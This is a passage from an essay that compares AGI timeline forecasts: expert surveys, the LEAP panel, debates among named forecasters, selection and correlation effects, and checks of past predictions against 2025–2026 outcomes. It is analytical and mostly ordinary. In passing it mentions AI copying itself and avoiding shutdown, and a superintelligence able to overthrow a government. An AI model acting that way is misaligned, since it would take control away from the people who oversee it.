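| Both events, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His recalculation gives 2110 for FAOL, while AI Impacts published 2116.) The year 2843 results from averaging in a minority of researchers who think full automation will almost certainly not happen for centuries. Their near-zero probabilities keep the average below 80% long after most other researchers' probabilities have reached 100%.

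In the short run, however, averaging raises the estimate. The mean twenty-year probability for FAOL is 12%, six times the median of 2%. This happens when most people give tiny probabilities and a few give large ones. For example, if five researchers say 1%, 1%, 2%, 2% and 55%, the mean is 12% and the median is 2%. For the years 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large group of researchers near 0% and another near 100%, so an average of about 50% would reflect very few researchers' views.

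A simple average also barely changes when a low estimate becomes much lower. If one forecaster says 10% and another goes from 1% to 0.1%, the average only falls from 5.5% to 5.05%. Some statisticians prefer to multiply the two odds and take the square root. With that method, the combined probability falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. Adamczewski couldn't use it because many of the fitted curves reach practically 0% or 100%, and a single such value would determine the result.

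His estimate moves the year when the probability reaches 50% from 2047 to 2073, but he has only moderate confidence that the two events should be merged and very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. He is much more confident that a summary should show how much the researchers disagree. For the probability that full automation is feasible by 2048, the middle half of their answers runs from 1% to 60%. Wording and averaging can explain why two headlines about the same survey differ by decades, but they don't explain most of the disagreement among researchers.

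### Old answers and new ones

Surveys also go out of date. The 50% year for HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, then 2047 in the 2023 survey, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Sarma and colleagues contrast the 2047 figure with prediction markets and models based on computing power, whose central estimates fall in the 2030s. Some of that difference probably comes from the methods, but the survey was more than two years old when they made the comparison, while market estimates had kept changing with the news.

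The next round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, has the same problem. AI Impacts released it in September 2026, but the researchers answered in 2024, before AI agents could do tasks that take people hours. People who quote the results as expert opinion in late 2026 are quoting views formed when AI systems were much weaker.

### Enthusiasts, professors and company heads

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an early test of whether forecasts depend on who is asked. In 2012 and 2013, they asked four groups when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

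| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 |
| Participants in conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek association for AI | 26 of 250 | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 2050 |

The AGI enthusiasts expected success only ten years sooner than the most-cited researchers, a smaller difference than question wording made in 2023. All four groups had to name years, a question format that tends to produce earlier dates. The year Karnofsky cited in 2016 for a 10% chance came from the most-cited group, which had 29 respondents.

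The LEAP panel is a better source for current opinion. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists, so it covers people who study the effects of AI as well as people who build it. In the panel's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 and a 50% chance that, if it does, it arrives by 2050. Multiplying the two gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The same calculation for 2039 gives 20%, because the median expert put the chance of arrival by then at 25% if AGI arrives before 2100.

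December 2046 is seven years into the eleven between 2039 and 2050. If the chance grows steadily over those years, the probability by then is

20% + 7/11 × 20% ≈ 33%

The median expert's twenty-year probability is about a third. This is approximate because it multiplies two medians, which may come from different people. Suppose three experts give AGI a 50%, 80% and 100% chance of arriving before 2100. Their chances that it comes by 2046, if it comes before 2100, are 10%, 40% and 90%, in some order. The two medians multiply to 32%. The true median of the three experts' probabilities of AGI by 2046 could be 20%, 32% or 40%, depending on which expert gave which answer, so finding it requires the individual responses.

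The panel's superforecasters also gave an 80% chance before 2100, and their median year, 2047, is just three years from the other group's. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising the panel's first results, reports that the heads of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic expected human-level AI much sooner, between 2026 and 2029.

Experts within the panel also disagree widely. The most optimistic quarter expected drugs discovered by AI to make up 50% of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, and the least optimistic quarter expected 10%. The two groups put the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81% and 30%, respectively, which it did in 2026.

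One of the panel's most quoted results shows how a summary can change the meaning of a survey answer. *Introducing LEAP*, the launch post, says that the average expert gives a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. A commenter objected that this misreports the answers. The panellists had estimated what share of the panel would choose each scenario as the best description of progress at the end of 2030. Someone certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario would answer 23%, while giving it almost no chance of being the majority's choice.

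### What changed among the same panellists

A survey's average may change because different people answered. LEAP can avoid this problem because 264 experts and superforecasters answered the same question about AI's impact in the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026. They used Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9, and the rise of humans at level 10.

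The experts' average expectation for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These are small changes for nine months in which AI progressed quickly, partly because larger individual changes offset each other. 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. However, the share of these experts who considered level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% in 2025 to 53% in 2026.

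The experts in the eighth wave gave, on average, a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040, while their medians imply a roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039. An average and a median aren't strictly comparable, but the answers suggest that some experts think AI could matter as much as agriculture without meeting the panel's definition of AGI.

The panel's answers about software tasks suggest that the experts think AGI requires more than the ability to do such tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Many people who forecast AGI by about 2030 would agree with these dates, but they expect AGI to follow two or three years after such an AI, whereas the panel expects it to take around twenty.

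### Erdil's twenty per cent

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has long been one of the best-informed people to argue that AGI is far off. He discussed timelines with Matthew Barnett, then a colleague, in Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil expected AI to transform the economy in 30 to 35 years or more, while Barnett expected 10 to 15. They worked in the same office with the same data, but disagreed about whether the ability to act independently over long periods is much harder to produce in AI than the specialised skills it already had.

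The April 2025 podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* described Erdil's forecast as 2045 or later. By November 2026, his median for full automation was 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he also gave about a 20% chance that an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. In the same conversation, Kokotajlo put the chance at more than 50%.

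If we treat Erdil's two numbers as points on one curve, they imply a hazard rate of about 10% a year until 2029 and about 4% a year from then until 2040. If the rate stays at 4%, his probability of full automation by December 2046 is about 60%. Erdil was invited to argue for longer timelines, yet his twenty-year probability is almost twice the median LEAP expert's, for an event that is probably harder to achieve. Kokotajlo's would presumably be above 90% if nobody slows AI down. Erdil's and Kokotajlo's probabilities therefore differ by a factor of two or three for the next two years, but by only about a third over twenty years.

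Their main disagreement is over what Erdil calls a *software-only singularity*. In this scenario, companies have a fixed amount of computing power and get no more outside data. Better AI finds ways to use these resources more efficiently, which produces still better AI, and the cycle continues long enough to fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to give it more than a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo expects companies to fully automate AI research quite soon, and thinks AI's remaining weaknesses, such as the huge amount of data it needs to learn something, will then disappear fairly quickly.

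### What changed Patel's mind

Paul Christiano, who invented the technique of training language models on human feedback, expects faster progress than Erdil does. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, there will be a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. Christiano argues that a system trained entirely inside a data centre, without long experience of the world, could acquire abilities that leave people with little chance of competing with it. If he is right, slow learning on the job, which is one step in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate, wouldn't delay such a system much.

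Patel had previously sided with Erdil. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and perhaps within months. He expected it to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

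He cites evidence from inside the companies, starting with METR's study of Anthropic. At OpenAI, the researchers who used AI most heavily went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 worth by the end of August. Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. These figures show that researchers are handing much more of their work to AI, though high spending on agents doesn't prove that they produce much.

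The other part of Patel's case comes from mathematics. He recalls that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In the autumn of 2026, one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields of mathematics, and replies that AI solved the problem without those abilities.

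Patel argues that this limitation should matter even less in AI research. Mathematicians prove theorems partly to understand the subject, so a long list of proofs without new concepts would disappoint them. AI companies mostly want changes that improve their models, whether or not anyone understands why they work. Citing conversations with the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, Patel also says that somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining known ideas. Persistent machines that know the whole literature might find many such combinations.

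Suppose Patel gave superintelligence by 2030 a 20% chance in the summer and gives it 60% now. His odds have risen from 1:4 to 3:2, which implies a likelihood ratio of 6. That update is reasonable for someone who thought AI would probably not reach this level in mathematics unless it was also about to automate research. Someone who expected, perhaps rightly, that AI would master problems with checkable answers whether or not it was close to automating research should have updated much less.

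### Experiments and computing power

AI researchers mostly agree on the order in which AI will advance. Those interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) described tools that speed up programming, then systems that handle parts of a project under human direction, and finally systems that carry out whole research cycles. All but two were willing to discuss an intelligence explosion as the natural result. The researchers differed greatly on when it would happen and how fast it would be.

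Forecasts depend heavily on how far extra researchers can make up for a lack of computing power. Cotra assumes that the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of research labour times the square root of computing power, so 100 times as much labour with the same computing power makes progress 10 times as fast. If the exponent on labour is 0.2 instead of 0.5, progress is only 2.5 times as fast.

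In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with half as much of each input. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress the most, and that halving researchers' effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it the least. This gives Erdil's view a little support, but an unusual number of people answered 0% or 100%, and Grace and colleagues suspected that some had misunderstood the question. Automated researchers might also choose experiments better, and so need fewer of them.

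Patel's comparison with mathematics is weakest here, because a computer can check a proof with little computation, whereas checking an idea about training often requires training a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that it can take a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model, and that researchers often have to work with ambiguous goals.

The same report describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. That would be three times the earlier pace, the top of the range that METR considered plausible for Anthropic. Experts in AI forecasting gave a median of 20% and superforecasters gave 8%. When told to assume that AI does better than human researchers on month-long projects, the estimates rose to 18%. People who are waiting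 for AI to do a month's research before they believe in an explosion would apparently still think one unlikely after AI had done it.

### Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

Faster research also uses up easy ideas. Suppose the next doubling of software efficiency takes six months and AI does more of the work after each doubling. If each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, the first ten take about 27 months in total. If each instead takes 20% more time, because the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them, the first ten take 13 years.

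These two scenarios look the same at the start, so two forecasters who accept every current measurement could disagree by more than a decade about when software will be a thousand times as efficient. More data from companies that are automating their research should narrow this disagreement.

### Benchmarks and jobs

Forecasters also disagree about whether good test results mean that AI is becoming useful. A reader of Patel's essay who used AI every day at work, and saw no sign of this, asked whether Patel had a real job where he did the same. Patel partly agrees in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He had argued for a year and a half that models lack basic abilities to learn, which makes them less productive, and he doesn't think GPT-6 could automate all office work. His forecast depends on AI first becoming good at AI research.

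*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. Experienced workers judged AI's output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from real occupations. In the spring of 2024, models acceptably completed about 60% of the tasks that take people an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, they completed more than 70%. Models improved across a broad range of tasks, which counts against the idea that AI is getting better only at programming and mathematics.

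It was also slower than a simple reading of METR's trend would suggest. If time horizons doubled every 4.7 months, they grew about ninefold over those fifteen months. With the value of β that fits GPT-6 Astra, a ninefold longer horizon would raise a 60% success rate to about 85%. Either AI improved more slowly at office work than at software, or success in office work depends less on how long a task takes. Mertens and colleagues estimate that, if recent trends continue, by 2030 models will do most text-based tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88–97% of the time. Even this would be some way short of LEAP's AGI, because many employers want more than the minimum and these tasks exclude work that AI can't attempt through text.

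### Who gains from a short forecast

Company leaders have an incentive to forecast early dates because they need to attract investors and staff. People often explain the forecasts this way, but the incentive alone doesn't show how wrong the forecasts are. Todd found the leaders only a little too optimistic about the eighteen months he examined. Leaders also know about models that nobody outside their companies has seen, which would lead them to forecast earlier dates even without this incentive.

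Academics have had a reason to lean the other way. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes how AI researchers got a reputation for overpromising, and how the "AI winters", the periods of disappointment that followed, made the field prefer rigorous results to predictions. According to the same paper, it is now very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers would confidently call out of reach for long. Some researchers say AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, but seem to live as they did before. That may be the same gap between stated and felt belief that Carlsmith noticed in himself.

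Individual cases fit the incentive theory badly. Erdil works for one of the leading AI companies and has the longest timeline of the people in these debates. When he helped found Mechanize, which Patel describes as a company dedicated to automating all work, he thought AGI was three decades away. Christiano has just joined OpenAI's board, though he gives his forecasts as a private citizen. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until their security and alignment are ready, which wouldn't obviously help OpenAI sell its products. These few cases can't show that incentives have no effect, but they do show that an employer's name is a poor guide to a forecast.

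### Who joins the field and who replies

People who think AGI is near have more reason to work on it. Suppose half of able young scientists think it is near and half think it is far, and the first group is three times as likely to join an AGI laboratory. Then 75% of the laboratory's staff will think AGI is near, even if working there has taught them nothing about when it will arrive. That 75% partly reflects who chose to apply, so it is weaker evidence that AGI is near than an outsider might assume.

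We don't know how strong this effect is among today's researchers. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, AGI enthusiasts gave dates ten years earlier than the most-cited researchers did, but the enthusiasts may also have known more about work on AGI.

Surveys add a second kind of selection, because people choose whether to reply. About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI were less likely to open the survey and would have answered differently. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that respondents were paid, and that only about 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. Only 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human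 machines. Those who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median estimate of extinction risk as everyone else.

These answers work well for the risk questions, which attracted most of the criticism, but they address timelines less directly. One measured bias made the average date slightly too late. Researchers who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia expected HLMI eleven years sooner than the others and were only 84% as likely as the average researcher to reply. If they made up 40% of respondents, they should have made up about 48%, and correcting for this would move the average date less than a year earlier. An unmeasured bias could have a larger effect, because 85% of the people contacted did not reply.

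### Forecasters who read each other

When many forecasters change their minds together, they may all have seen good evidence, or they may be following each other. Both happened in November 2026. Patel cites METR's study first, and Lifland and colleagues based their revision on it. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo and Lifland, also helped Patel research and write his essay. The forecasts by Patel and by Lifland and colleagues therefore count as much less than two independent opinions.

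The loss of information can be very large. If *n* forecasters' errors have a correlation of ρ with each other, their average is only as accurate as the average of

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of just 0.1, the 264 matched LEAP panellists would be worth 9.7 independent ones, and all 2,778 respondents to the 2023 survey would be worth 10. Asking ten times as many people would add almost nothing. Nobody has measured ρ for AGI forecasts, because that requires knowing the right answer.

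There is also evidence against heavy deference, at least among ordinary AI researchers. If they mostly copied one another, their numbers would be close together. But when asked in 2023 for the probability of HLMI within twenty years, 15% of them said 4% or less and another 15% said 75% or more. Many seem not to know how widely their views differ. Grace and colleagues also had respondents compare their own views on the timing of HLMI with those of a typical colleague in the field. Only 10% thought they disagreed a lot, while 44% saw little disagreement. Some researchers could easily be deferring to a consensus that they wrongly believe exists.

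It is sensible for forecasters to give some weight to each other's estimates. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start with the same prior and follow Bayes's rule must agree if each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. Forecasters who still disagree after sharing their estimates must therefore have started with different priors, or one of them thinks the other is reasoning badly.

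### Attempts to make opponents agree

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested whether discussion brings forecasters who disagree closer together. Its first large attempt was a tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in AI and other dangers. Participants made forecasts alone, then in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams whose members tried to persuade each other. Months of argument produced very little agreement. By the end, the median AI expert still put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Lack of effort might explain this, since some participants had not engaged much with the other side.

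*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg et al., 2024), the institute's next study, was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks in the spring of 2023 reading each other's arguments, talking with experts, and looking for questions whose answers would change their minds. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

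Lack of effort can't explain that result. Different expectations for the next few years can't either, because the two groups made similar forecasts for most of the events up to 2030. The most useful short-term question they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by 2030 that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

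The groups agreed much more about timelines than about risk. Both put the chance that AI will match people at nearly all economically important work by 2100 at around 90%. They disagreed mainly about what would happen afterwards, with the sceptics expecting slower change and more time for people to respond. The worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted stronger evidence before accepting something so far outside ordinary experience. These habits of mind work like different priors, and they did not change in eight weeks.

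Only 22 people took part, and the institute chose them for their opposed views, so the study can't show how stubborn forecasters are in general. Results from LEAP's matched panellists suggest that forecasters do respond to events. In the summer of 2025, the superforecasters' average on Silver's scale was 0.36 levels below the experts', and by the spring of 2026 it was 0.17 below. That gap halved over nine months of AI news, whereas eight weeks of organised argument closed only about a fifth of the gap in the institute's study, which concerned a different question.

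## How earlier estimates turned out

These forecasters have resolved very few of their disagreements by arguing, but many older predictions have passed their dates, so we can check them. The most famous is from Herbert Simon, who co-wrote some of the first AI programs and later won the Nobel prize in economics. *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1985, the most successful AI programs were expert systems, which applied hand-written rules to narrow jobs such as checking orders for computer parts.

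Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that people would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine", better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, would more likely than not exist by the end of the twentieth century.

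All three expected success too early, but their mistakes are not equally bad. Simon was certain of success by 1985, so its absence refuted his forecast. Good only said "more probable than not". If he meant 60%, he gave a 40% chance to what happened. A sceptic who had given such a machine a 5% chance would have given what happened 95%, a likelihood ratio of only 0.95/0.4, or about 2.4, in the sceptic's favour.

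People remember some early predictions of human-level AI partly because they were bold and wrong. In a 1972 poll of 67 experts in AI and computer science, which AI Impacts summarises, about a third expected machines to match human intelligence in 20 years, another third in 50 years, and the rest later. The median answer was therefore about 2022. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that most surveys since 2005 have put AGI 20 to 40 years away, which is sooner than the 1972 median of 50 years. However, the 1972 poll apparently offered no choice between 20 and 50 years.

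### The pull of twenty years

The largest study of old predictions is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). It uses 257 predictions about AI that two researchers had collected from literature published since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

He and Kaj Sotala then tested two popular theories about such dates. One is that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. This failed, since only 12 of the 55 forecasters whose lifespans they could estimate named a year within five years of their expected death. The other is that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. This did better, because 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead. If people had spread their predictions evenly over the next fifty years, 20% would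 have been in that range. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed much the same pattern.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls two decades a "sweet spot" for people who predict radical change. Twenty years is near enough to attract attention, but far enough to allow for a string of breakthroughs that people can barely imagine today. A shorter forecast is easier to challenge, because a technology that will transform the world within ten years is usually already in limited use. Bostrom adds that twenty years may be about as long as the forecaster's remaining career, so a wrong prediction would do less damage to their reputation.

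This explanation is plausible, but the data don't confirm it. Someone who believes in a constant hazard rate will also keep giving the same number of years, without considering their reputation. Nearly two-thirds of the predictions were outside the 16-to-25-year range, and several people, including Kurzweil and Moravec, appear in the data more than once.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that 62 experts and 33 non-experts had made almost identical predictions, and concluded that expertise added nothing. That conclusion rests on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. They had apparently used a column that recorded whether the prediction relied on expert authority instead of a model or an argument. As a result, the AGI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter counted as non-experts,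 while Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the *Life* article about Minsky, counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by who had made them:

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
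| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ quite a lot, though each is small. Twenty-year forecasts seem most common among people who work on AGI and professional futurists, and much less common among other AI researchers. The table doesn't show who was right. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which uses an edited version of the same data, half of the forecasters did not expect AGI to become more likely than not until 2037 or later.

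### From too early to too late

By the early 2020s, earlier failures had made many researchers cautious. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, published the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Mitchell (2021) blamed the field's cycles of excitement and disappointment partly on how little anyone understands intelligence. She wrote that self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions had proved much harder to build than people expected. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found that most combined survey estimates for human-level AI had moved later since 2016, to between 2040 and 2070.

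AI then began to improve faster than people predicted. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites reviews from 2023 which found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and that AI experts had underestimated it even more. Experts had thought it would take years for AI to write a high-school history essay. However, an analysis of a forecasting tournament with cash prizes, published by Open Philanthropy, found that people had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

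### The forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the website AI Digest that asked them to forecast where AI would be at the end of the year. Epoch AI analysed the results. Most of the forecasters had found the survey through the site's newsletter or posts on X, and they expected AGI unusually soon. Half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Some also gave a range they were 80% sure would contain the answer.

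| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that held the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
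| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, and their ranges contained the outcome about 77% of the time on average, close to the intended 80%. But the nearly perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered after it. These errors offset each other, so the combined forecast was more accurate than either group's.

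The revenue forecast was the least accurate, partly because the survey's starting figure was several months old. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even starting from that figure, the many forecasters who expected revenue to double or triple in a year would have predicted about $19 billion at most. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold.

Forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well on the benchmark questions as those who expected it later. Their average score was −0.014, against +0.059 for the others, and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally good, a gap between the averages at least that large would appear 39% of the time.

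People who expected AGI sooner generally predicted higher benchmark scores. But people who agree about the scores can still disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives Lifland and Erdil as examples. Their AGI dates differ mainly because Erdil puts less weight than Lifland on high benchmark scores as evidence that AGI is close, so a year of benchmark results can't show which of them is right.

### Eighteen months of underestimates

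Todd compared forecasts over a longer period, up to October 2026, and found larger errors. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to eighteen months.

Todd's own forecasts were higher than most people's but still too low. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. Todd had guessed $225 billion for the leading companies, which may turn out too high.

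He gives a convincing reason for his errors. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and early in 2025 nobody could tell whether this would last, so he placed many of his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was sensible given the uncertainty, but the new trend continued. He also correctly expected, as most forecasters did, that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Someone who forecasts AGI based on AI's economic effects has had much less reason to change their mind than someone who forecasts it based on what AI can do.

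### Grading *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* scenario included enough dated detail to be checked against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated how fast events were moving compared with their scenario. For example, they had predicted that a leading AI company would be worth $500 billion by June 2025, two months after the scenario was published. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, which is about a third of the predicted pace. But its annualised revenue reached $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted. Averaged across all categories, events moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

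That average depends on how the predictions are weighted. When Lifland and Kokotajlo weighted every prediction equally, instead of grouping them by category first, the mean rose to 75% and the median to 84%, though they considered this a worse measure. One of their published graphs also contained an error. The time horizon of AI models grew at 66% of the pace shown in that graph, but at 104% of the pace their model had actually implied.

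The overall estimate of progress, as a percentage of the scenario's predicted pace, was later raised to 75%, and in August 2026 Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%. The scenario covers about 32 months, from April 2025 to the end of 2027. Its final events would happen in mid-2029 at 65% of the predicted pace, in early 2029 at 70%, and in the spring of 2028 at 90%. All of these dates are well within twenty years.

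The amount by which AI was speeding up AI research was behind schedule in February, but in November Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's study of Anthropic that it was five months ahead. This is the most important measure, because the scenario's later events depend much more on it than on what OpenAI is worth. The November estimate is uncertain, but it shows that an average pace is a poor guide to what happens next.

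### The miss in mathematics

Forecasters made their largest error about mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when AI would solve an important unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. According to Todd, the median answer was about 2054. On 8 September 2026, *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges* (Kahn, 2026) reported the first solution, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow.

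A second followed within three months. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge worked with Anthropic's Claude for about six weeks and released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The proof was about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step, and the organisations behind Lean confirmed it the next day.

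If a researcher gives an event a 50% chance of happening within about 29 years, and the same chance in each year, the chance that it happens in the first 21 months is about 4%. So the result was very surprising by the median researcher's own estimate. Better-informed forecasters had given it nearly as low a chance. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) reports the answers of 277 experts to a similar question that August and September. Their median estimate was a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. Assuming the same chance in each year, that implies about 6% for the following twelve months. Todd, who expected faster progress than most of them, gave 7% by the end of 2027.

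The few people who foresaw this kind of progress got little credit. For example, Todd notes that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted it in July 2025, and that Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

Mathematicians seem to have been just as surprised. When OpenAI published solutions to hundreds of other open problems in October, Tim Santens wrote in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he had considered one of the results "complete science fiction".

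Early AI researchers expected progress sooner than it came. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. A computer did not beat the reigning world chess champion in a match until 1997. Forecasts about AI and mathematics have predicted achievements decades too early and, later, decades too late, which is a good reason to use ranges that are wide in both directions.

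Armstrong and Sotala had offered a reason to expect such errors. They distinguished problems that need "grind", or steady work and money, from those that need insight, and thought people could forecast only the first kind with much success. Their example of a problem that needed insight was the Riemann hypothesis, which AI solved fourteen years later with six weeks of work. This may mean that, with enough computing power, grind can solve some problems that seemed to need insight. If AGI's missing pieces are like that, they could arrive sooner than their difficulty for people suggests. But this may not apply to good judgement, which is much harder to check than a proof.

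The mathematics forecast in the 2024 survey was 28 years too late, so the same researchers' other forecasts, including the one for HLMI, may well be too late too. Moving their HLMI date 28 years earlier would be a mistake, though, because HLMI also includes physical work.

Some people had said long before what such a result would mean to them. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI solved Millennium problems. He complains that some sceptics now ask for a new achievement each time AI reaches the last one. He has a point. They had in effect made a conditional forecast, so they should now either revise their estimates or explain why the old condition was a poor one.

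The exact wording of a question still affects how accurate a forecast appears. In mid-2026, the 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) gave a median date of December 2035. The question requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. Because journals are slow to publish, the official resolution date may be closer to the forecast than the date when AI produces the proof.

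### Deadlines that passed

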